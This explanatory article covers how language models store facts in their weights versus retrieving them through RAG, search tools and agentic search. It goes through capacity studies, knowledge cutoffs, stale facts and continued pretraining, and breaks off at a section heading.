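# Retrieval and search in language models: what fixed training knowledge lacks and when looking things up helps

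## What a model knows from training and what it looks up

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Each prediction depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights, also called parameters, are a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well, and they stay fixed afterward. The context is the text available to the model as it produces an answer, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents that come with them. It changes with every question, without changing the weights.

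A language model learns facts as it learns to predict text. After training on many sentences about British money, it will complete "the currency of the United Kingdom is the" with "pound". Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Closed-book answering means using only this knowledge, without retrieved text or a search tool.

The knowledge stored in a model's weights, called parametric knowledge, stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5 is September 2024, so its weights cannot hold the result of a 2025 election. Models also have gaps before the cutoff, particularly in long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training text. When a fact is missing, a language model still predicts plausible text and may give a fluent false answer, where a database would return an empty result.

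Retrieval means finding text that states the needed fact and putting it into the model's context, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it.

### Three arrangements

Developers do this in three main ways, and an invented question shows how they differ. How old was the current mayor of Eskerby when the town's tramway opened? Suppose Eskerby elected Ana Holt last spring, Holt was born in March 1971, and the tramway opened in June 1998. The right answer is 27. A closed-book model whose training cutoff was before the election cannot work this out because it doesn't know that Holt is mayor. It may instead calculate the age of Holt's predecessor, Peter Lund, or produce a plausible number.

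In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages once, before the model writes anything. A component called the retriever compares the question with a collection of documents and picks the passages that match it best, perhaps five of them. For the Eskerby question, these might be two articles on the tramway, a page about the town council, an old report of Lund's election and a list of tram fares. They include the opening date but not Holt's date of birth, because a biography that never mentions trams does not closely match the question. The model cannot search again, so it has to answer from its weights and these five passages, one of which points to the wrong mayor.

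With a search tool, unlike with RAG, the model decides whether to search and words the query itself. The context describes the tool, and the model can either answer at once or write a query. If it writes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context. Here the model might search for "mayor of Eskerby" and get Holt's name. If the system permits only one call, the two dates must still come from the weights.

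Agentic search repeats the step. After reading the results, the model writes another query, opens a page or stops. It finds Holt's name, searches for it, reads a date of birth in a council biography, and searches for the opening of the tramway. Suppose one page gives 1997, the year of a ceremonial first run, and another gives 1998. The model can open the operator's own history, settle on 1998 and answer 27. This takes at least three queries and several pages of reading. Many products allow several search calls, so the line between a search tool and agentic search is blurry in practice, but the search becomes agentic once the results of one query shape the next.

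### A short history

Research in early 2020 set up the contrast between knowledge stored in a model's weights and knowledge it looks up. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a network which holds facts only in its weights must grow to hold more of them. They trained a model together with a retriever, rewarding the retriever for passages that made the right missing words more probable, and added an empty "null document" for cases where no passage was needed. In the same month, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) tested how well models of up to about 11 billion weights could answer questions with no outside text, and named the task closed-book question answering. The term RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), whose system searched 21 million hundred-word passages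 of Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a test built from real Google queries, it got 44.5% right, against 34.5% for the 11-billion-weight closed-book model, even though the part that wrote the answers had only 400 million weights. Its answers also depended on which version of the documents it searched. Asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018, it was right about 70% of the time when the copy of Wikipedia matched the year in question and at most 12% of the time when it did not.

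The next systems searched larger databases or gave the model more control over its searches. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which looks up new passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens for each 64-token stretch of text. It predicted text about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the weights. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll, quote a passage and stop, for up to 100 actions per question. This was effectively agentic search. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to decide when to call a search engine, a calculator and other tools, using examples the model had generated. The training kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. In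 tests, the model made at most one call per input and could not refine a query after seeing the results.

Consumer products soon combined language models with search. Microsoft launched a version of Bing with a chat assistant in February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) described an assistant that searches for some questions and not others. Its *Introducing deep research* (2025) described an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes planning, searching and backtracking before it writes a report with citations. According to Mohan's *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (2026), Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries in prose, passed a billion monthly users within a year of its American launch.

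### The case for retrieval

The argument behind all these systems has five premises:

1. Some of the facts that people need are missing from the weights.
2. Text stating those facts exists, and the system can find it.
3. The model answers better with that text than without it.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.
5. The model can tell when to look.

Whether looking things up helps can vary from one question to the next. A system that fetches passages for every question needs no method for deciding when to search, but it also searches when the model would have answered correctly anyway. Those searches take extra time and computation, and they may return text that misleads the model.

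A fact counts here as missing from the weights when the model cannot produce it unaided, whether or not the training data contained it. Facts about recent events are missing because they were absent from the training data, but models also fail to recall facts that were present. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is entirely public. A search of that text found the answers to 66.2% of the questions in the Natural Questions test. On those questions, models with 2.2 billion weights still answered only about 25% correctly closed-book.

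This also explains why retrieval can help even when a model has already trained on the documents it retrieves. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion weights and let them retrieve either from new documents or from their training documents. Retrieving from the training documents gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new ones, so most of the benefit came from access to text the models had already seen. The proportion may well be lower for much larger models, which recall more of what they have read.

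The second premise depends on the documents and the retriever, not on how well the model reads. In a fact-checking test, the first ten results from Lewis and colleagues' system included a Wikipedia article that human annotators had marked as evidence 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, even a very capable model that relies on those results can't check the claim unless it learned the necessary facts in training.

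Researchers test the third premise on its own with oracle retrieval, which skips the search and gives the model a passage known to contain the answer. When Gu and colleagues did this, the scores of their 2.2-billion-weight models rose from about 25% to about 50%. The models still missed about half the questions with the answer in the passage, though the scoring was strict and required one of the listed answers word for word. Models with 561 million weights rose only from under 1% to between 2% and 3%, which shows that a passage is of little use to a model that can't read competently.

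Lookup times vary too widely to judge the fourth premise in general. Borgeaud and colleagues could query their 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds, while a deep research report can take half an hour. Toolformer provides early, mixed evidence on whether a model can tell when to look something up. Schick and colleagues tested it on completing factual statements and found that, under ordinary settings, it called a tool for 40.3% of the items. It scored 44.3% on the items where it made no call, compared with 34.9% across all items with tools switched off, so it had some ability to tell which items it could handle alone. But it used the tools too little, since overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% when the researchers pushed it to call one nearly every time.

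### Counting answers gained and lost

Whether retrieval helps on a given set of questions comes down to a count. Ask every question twice, once closed-book and once with retrieval. Some answers turn from wrong to right; these are the answers gained. Others turn from right to wrong, for example because a retrieved passage describes a different person of the same name, and these are the answers lost. The rest do not change. It follows that:

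net change in accuracy = (share answered wrongly closed-book × fraction of these gained) − (share answered rightly closed-book × fraction of these lost)

If *a* is closed-book accuracy, *g* is the fraction of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *l* is the fraction of right answers that retrieval makes wrong, then retrieval changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*g* − *a* *l*. This holds for any system by definition, but *g* and *l* have to be measured for different kinds of questions.

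A hypothetical system corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. Two models each use it on 1,000 questions.

| | Right closed-book | Gained | Lost | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 300 | 280 | 30 | 550 |
| Strong model | 900 | 40 | 90 | 850 |

The weak model improves by 25 percentage points and the strong one gets worse by 5, although the retriever, the documents and both rates are the same. The strong model gets worse because it has few wrong answers for retrieval to correct and many right ones that retrieval can turn wrong. Retrieval helps when closed-book accuracy, *a*, is below *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is 80% here, and harms when it is above that.

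Real models have different rates, which can reverse the result. A strong model may be better at ignoring a bad passage. If it lost only 2% of its right answers, it would lose 18 and gain 40, so retrieval would help it. A weak model may be unable to use a good passage, as with the smallest nanochat models, and then having many wrong answers to correct is no advantage. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice tests, where their larger and more thoroughly trained models tended to gain more accuracy from retrieval than the smaller ones.

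In the same example, the strong model's score depends on when it searches, even though the retriever stays the same. It scores 90% if it never searches and 85% if it always does. If it searched only on the 100 questions it would otherwise get wrong, it would keep all 900 right answers, add 40, and reach 94%.

Published results often give only the accuracy before and after retrieval, not how many wrong answers retrieval corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. The rise from 25.0% to 50.3% in one of the nanochat models could mean that retrieval corrected about a third of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, or that it corrected 40% and spoiled a fifth. The difference matters to a user whose question the model already answers correctly. Many models also give somewhat different answers on a rerun, so some answers change between right and wrong without any help from the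 passages. Separating this variation from the effect of retrieval takes repeated runs.

The identity classifies every answer as either right or wrong, so an abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, counts the same as a false statement. A system that replaced a hundred false answers with admissions of ignorance would show a net change of zero.

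## How many facts the weights can hold, and which are missed

A model can fail to state a fact for three reasons. Training may never have stored the fact in the weights. The weights may hold it, but the question may not bring it out. Or the model may answer correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The nanochat models missed about three quarters of the questions whose answers appeared in their training text, and an accuracy score can't show which reason explains each miss.

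*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stored fact that a model can't always recall. The band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, yet fail to answer when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The link between band and club is in the weights, but the model retrieves it for only one of the two questions. Recall can also be unreliable when the question stays the same. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes correct answers to which a model gives a low probability. A model that always writes its most probable answer gets such questions wrong every time, but would sometimes get them right if it sampled many answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded these rare correct answers made them dependable without teaching the model any new facts.

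The reasons a model misses a fact call for different remedies. A larger model or more training text may supply a fact that was never stored, but a model that stored the fact and still misses it needs better recall. Retrieval can help in every case, but how much it helps, and for how long, depends on which reason is most common.

### Measuring capacity in bits

A model's size limits how much it can store. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing one of 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. If each weight is an 8-bit number, a model with *P* weights can hold at most 8*P* bits. Experiments are needed to find out how close training comes to that limit.

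Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can hold, because the information in real text is hard to count. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, chosen at random from lists of known length, such as 200 cities and 300 universities. Together with the choice of pronoun, these details amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers trained models from scratch on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. Most of the models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

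They then looked only at the words that carried facts. A model that has learned nothing about a person gives the true birth city a probability of 1 in 200. A model that is certain of it has stored log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6 bits, since one bit of doubt remains. Adding this up over *N* people and dividing by the number of parameters *P* gives the capacity ratio:

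bits per parameter = *N* × [(log₂ *N*₀ − name loss) + (log₂ *S*₀ − detail loss)] / *P*

Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and each loss is the model's remaining uncertainty, in bits per person. The formula includes names because the model also has to learn which of the possible people exist.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Changing the architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by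 a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They enlarged the dataset until the total amount memorized stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

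The random-string study tested whether a model can reproduce an exact sequence, while the biography study, which reworded each biography at every appearance, tested whether a model can attach a detail to a name. The lower figure is more relevant for estimating how many facts a model can hold. In both studies, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Suppose it used all of this for the founding years of institutions. Each founding year would take about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. The table applies Allen-Zhu and Li's ratios to this model, although they measured them on much smaller ones.

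| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Total storage | Founding years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 16 billion bits | 1.8 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 8 billion bits | 0.9 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.4 billion bits | 44 million |

All three counts are too high, since the model must also store the institutions' names and uses many of its weights for grammar and reasoning. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per parameter, can store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. For facts of that kind, how often training repeats them is probably a tighter limit than space.

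### What models of different sizes can state

Real training text is messier than invented biographies, and developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes or training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests what models know by asking them obscure questions. The test, first released in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a museum, journal or town, or for the field and work of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning. Six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, are used to set the tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that all six missed.

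Li ran the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. This slow rise is consistent with storage that grows in proportion to size, because a few facts appear very often on the web and a vast number hardly appear at all. Each rarer tier therefore contains many more facts than the one before, and a model needs several times the capacity to store them.

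The result most relevant to retrieval is that models of a given size have not clearly improved at recalling obscure facts. On many other tests, small models now match the scores of much larger models from a few years ago. Li cites an estimate, known as the densing law, that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval runs up to 0.33 points a month, so a gain of about 4 points a year is still consistent with the data. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at fixed size.

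The original version of this work had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, some because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version changed the scoring, dropped 89 questions and gave ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. These ranges are too wide for the size estimates to be of much use. The finding about time is much more reliable because it relies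 on open models whose sizes are known, and it held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran, including separate adjustments for each developer.

The test measures models' answers, which don't fully reflect what they store. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Caution may account for most of the drop in score, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model was cautious or didn't know the answer.

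### The claim of exponential capacity

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This appears to contradict the proportional rule. If large models worked this way, a modest increase in width would let the weights hold vastly more facts, and the argument from limited storage would fail.

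The researchers generated random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with no pattern linking subject to object, and searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn them all. As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the width needed rose only from about 3 to about 19. A logarithmic curve fitted these measurements, and statistical tests rejected a straight line and a power law. Ruling out the power law took the largest datasets, since it also fitted acceptably up to 6,240 facts.

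The growth is exponential only when the count leaves out most of the model's parameters. A language model's embedding table holds one list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave each invented entity its own token, so the table gained a row with every new entity, and they counted the table separately from the rest of the network. At 49,920 facts there were 16,640 entities, and the table held 99% of all parameters.

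Most of the information must have been in the table. Picking one object out of 16,640 takes about 14 bits, so the whole dataset contains about 700,000 bits. The network had 4,617 parameters outside the table, and even at 32 bits each, these could hold at most about 148,000 bits. With the table included, the model had about 321,000 parameters, which works out to 2.2 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues do the same calculation and get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more, which is almost exactly Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

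The researchers found further support by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 and reducing the number of entities, which shrank the table. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the table could hold less, so the rest of the network had to hold more, and the model needed a width of about 46. The two cases come to roughly 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted.

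Large language models have a fixed vocabulary and write most names with several tokens, so learning about a new person or town adds no row to the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues note that they did not test whether their logarithmic curve holds in that case. They also used very few facts and no natural language. The study does establish that training methods matter a great deal. When the researchers tuned only two settings, as some earlier studies had, the width needed grew much faster than under their full procedure, which tuned several more and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The study gives no reason to think that an 8-billion-parameter model holds much more than the proportional rule suggests.

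### Rare facts and forced errors

If an 8-billion-parameter model has room for an encyclopedia, the facts it lacks should mostly be those its training text seldom states. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately as that count rose, and did badly on questions with few such documents. Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models got larger. According to Li, accuracy in their study rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. A larger model therefore knows more of these long-tail facts but still misses some.

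For a model to learn a fact, its training text has to repeat the fact itself often, not just mention the subject. Among the entities in Li's test with pages in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models recognized the name 73% of the time but gave the right founding year only 47% of the time. For entities with pages in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely give the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns. Li suggests this is because citations constantly repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date usually appears in a single section of its Wikipedia page. Shared names also make recognition harder. After adjustment for citation counts, models recognized researchers with common East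 Asian surnames 22.6% of the time and those with distinctive names 44.6% of the time.

Users can't judge whether a model's answer is reliable by how famous its subject is. Questions about years are particularly risky, because a wrong year can still look plausible. Models got 37% to 47% of the questions about years wrong, compared with under 1% of those about capitals.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to false statements as well as gaps. The argument concerns facts that follow no rule, such as a particular dog's birthday, and does not depend on how much the weights can hold. Suppose a text contains 10,000 statements of dogs' birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern dogs mentioned only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, gives a chance of about 2,000 in 10,000, or 20%, that one more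 true statement from the same source would be new.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies of the source it learned from. Such a model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But for an unseen dog it has no way to tell the one true date from the 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. In outline, the theorem says:

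rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small statistical terms

Perfect memory would not prevent these errors, because they come from facts missing from the model's training data. The bound applies to a model that generates statements freely after its initial training. Developers can train the model further to decline to answer or to avoid such subjects, which makes it less calibrated in this sense but also less often wrong. The bound also does not force errors about facts that appear many times in training or that follow from rules, as in arithmetic, so errors about those facts have other causes.

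### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues argue that the largest models now get rare facts wrong mainly because they fail to recall them, not because they never stored them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and, in separate prompts, asked it to continue the text or answer a direct question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either prompt were correct. To check whether the model knew the fact in a useful way, they asked four questions without the surrounding text. If the fact was which club Oasis first played in, for example, they would ask for the club in two questions and the band in the other two. The model had to pass all four.

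Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but they could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. The gap was widest for rare facts, as results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| | Most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts that the model recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

On the least-viewed pages, about 35% of all facts were stored but could not be recalled directly, while only 5.5% were not stored at all. Smaller models failed to store many more facts. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version still lacked 23%.

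Some models are designed to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which is usually called thinking. Thinking let these models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Recalling these facts requires no chain of reasoning, so the extra text probably helps by bringing up related material. Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. With thinking on, the strongest models still missed 11–12% of all the facts.

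The study's design makes the gap between storage and recall look larger than many users would find it. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four only 75% of the time. The results for each question order give a better idea of ordinary use. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when it reversed that order. The reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model had stored the link but had trouble producing the answer. The storage test may also be too lenient, since a hundred words of context could help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess, but the selection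 was automated.

Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence of how well models know local records, minor court cases or company documents. The best models correctly answered only about 22–28% of Li's hardest questions, the seventh tier, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Thinking helped most in the third and fourth tiers and not at all in the seventh. Both sets of results are consistent with large models holding most encyclopedic facts but recalling some of them poorly, and lacking many facts that are more obscure.

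### What lookup changes

A model with a search tool does not need to store each fact in its weights. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. The first half of their theorem covers a model that relies on memory alone. To answer correctly whatever the facts turn out to be, such a model needs different weights for every possible set of answers. Each additional independent fact multiplies the number of possible sets, so the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

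The second half shows that a model with a suitable lookup tool can avoid this limit. When asked where Kim Perial was born, the model only has to copy the name into a query, such as "find birthplace for Kim Perial", and then copy the result into its answer. Because the same procedure works for any name, a model of fixed size can answer questions about any number of people, as long as the database grows to hold the facts.

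Odonnat (2026), in slides of the same title, reports small-model experiments that agree with both halves. For models that memorized, the smallest size that could recall 95% of the facts rose linearly with the number of facts, up to about 100,000. For models with a database tool, this size stopped rising beyond a certain number of facts. With few facts to learn, models trained to use the tool memorized the answers anyway and failed when the researchers switched to a new database. With more facts, they learned a general method for writing queries and could look up facts that had never appeared in their training. Related facts took up less room in the weights than independent ones, so memorizing real knowledge takes somewhat less room than a count of facts implies.

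The theorem holds under generous assumptions. Every fact has the form of a name, an attribute and a value. The database contains the needed fact and has no errors, each query has one answer, and the tool returns exactly that answer. The proof therefore assumes that the right text exists, that the system finds it, and that reading it is trivial. A web search for Kim Perial might instead return pages about two people of that name, or none that mentions a birthplace. The result establishes that a model's size need not limit the number of facts it can deliver, but gives no estimate of how often a real search will succeed.

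Large models still need lookup even if recall is now their main weakness on encyclopedic facts. Singh and colleagues found that retrieval helps even when a model has already trained on the documents. But developers can also improve recall of stored facts by letting the model think for longer or by using reinforcement learning, and neither method adds text that might mislead the model. If these methods raise closed-book accuracy far enough (above 80% in the earlier example), retrieving for every question loses more answers than it gains.

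Alternatives to retrieval help little with facts that the weights never held. *Beyond Reasoning* found that reinforcement learning can make a correct answer reliable only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. A model that never saw a town's founding date in training can produce it only by chance.

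## Why trained-in knowledge goes out of date and is hard to update

### New, stale and private facts

No matter how large a model is or how well it recalls what it has learned, some facts are missing from its weights. A new fact dates from after the training text ended. A stale fact was true when the training text was written but has since changed. A private fact never appeared in any text the developer could collect. In the Eskerby example, Ana Holt's election is a new fact, and it makes the statement that Peter Lund is mayor stale. The council's staff files are private, so training on later text would add the election but not the files.

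Stale facts are the hardest to notice because the model recalls them correctly from its training data. When a user asks about an event after the cutoff, the model may not rate any answer as especially likely. When the user asks who the mayor is, one answer is clearly the most likely, and thousands of old pages may have repeated it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 3.1 model from Meta whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that European rules of February 2024 had made 15 the limit, and it did not warn that its information might be old.

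Facts also go out of date at different speeds. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a test of 600 questions divided into four types.

| Type | How the answer behaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never changes | Which breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
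| Fast-changing | Changes within a year or less | Which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? |

Djokovic did not play in that tournament, so a good answer has to correct the question's premise. A question's type can also change. For example, a question about an unmarried person's current spouse has a false premise only until that person marries. The answers need regular updates too. The right answer to the board game question was Dorfromantik in 2023, but later winners have replaced it.

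Vu and colleagues tested models without search in April 2023. GPT-4 was generally the best on fast-changing and recent facts, but it never got more than 15% of these questions right. It declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones, while ChatGPT declined 16%. Larger models did no better, as one would expect when the answer is newer than the training text.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of a particular subject can end years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked how well each model predicted the text of each version. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff.

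The RedPajama models were trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet they best predicted article versions from around mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. Crawls, the bulk copies of the web that supply most training text, contain much old material, and over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023. Deduplication software also misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of an article can outnumber the newest. Models trained on the Pile, an older dataset, did match their stated Wikipedia date, and the Pile's makers had deliberately included that copy of Wikipedia three times.

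In the models that Cheng and colleagues could test, the effective cutoff for New York Times articles matched the end of the training data. Newspaper articles rarely change after publication, so the training data contains few outdated versions of them. A model's knowledge of the news may therefore be current up to its stated cutoff while its knowledge of frequently revised text, such as tax rules or software manuals, is years out of date.

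Pęzik and colleagues looked for the same limit by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and locating the dates at which scores suddenly dropped. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a declared cutoff in mid-2024, but its scores fell in September 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has a declared cutoff of January 2025, and its scores fell in two steps, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its refusal rate also rose from 28.7% to 46.8% after the first step, so refusals may explain part of that decline. A model's knowledge sometimes also extends a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

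Models are poor at judging their own training cutoffs. When asked, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its scores fell, and xAI's Grok 4 gave November 2023, although it answered well on events up to late 2024. One likely reason is that most sentences carry no date. A page that calls Lund "the current mayor" looks the same to the model whether it was written last month or ten years ago. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared two ways of finding what year a model assumes it is: asking directly and checking which verb tense it uses for dated events. It found no consistent mechanism inside the models for answering the direct question. Developers can put today's date in the context, which lets a model work out that time has passed but not which of its facts have changed.

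### Continued training on newer text

The most direct remedy is continued pretraining, in which developers resume the original training on newer text. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, because each weight affects many predictions, and a change that improves predictions on the new text can worsen those the model learned earlier.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that training six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's cutoff caused little forgetting overall. They used a single machine with eight H200 processors. Training on 6 billion tokens of high-quality text worked about as well as training on a broader selection of 40 billion. On questions about news after the cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on older news rose by 0.027, and each model's average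 over thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting point.

These averages conceal many changed answers. The table gives answers gained and lost on news after the cutoff, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | True/false: gained | Lost | Multiple choice: gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
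| Llama 3.2, 1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Guessing probably accounts for many of the true/false changes, since an unsure model can switch answers after any adjustment to its weights. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too, and the average gain across all six was 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized pages. It also suggests that much of the improvement from the new training came from better guesses about recent news rather than from new facts.

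*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) reports much worse results with a smaller body of text. The researchers repeatedly trained three models on the latest revisions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places. The models kept getting better at predicting the pages, but they gained facts in one pass and lost them in the next, and they barely learned facts about rarely mentioned subjects. Scores on unrelated tests fell from the first pass onward. A penalty that kept the model close to its original behavior prevented this decline, but it also prevented most of the learning. The best version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 47% on rarely mentioned subjects, up 3 points. The original model scored 55% when it could retrieve from the same pages.

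Differences in the training text probably explain much of the disagreement. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in Öncel and colleagues' data were new to the crawls, so the models trained on old material along with the new. Mousavi and colleagues trained on a narrow set of pages many times. Continued pretraining looks fairly safe for updating a model's knowledge broadly, but it is an unreliable way to teach a model a particular set of facts.

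### Fine-tuning on new facts

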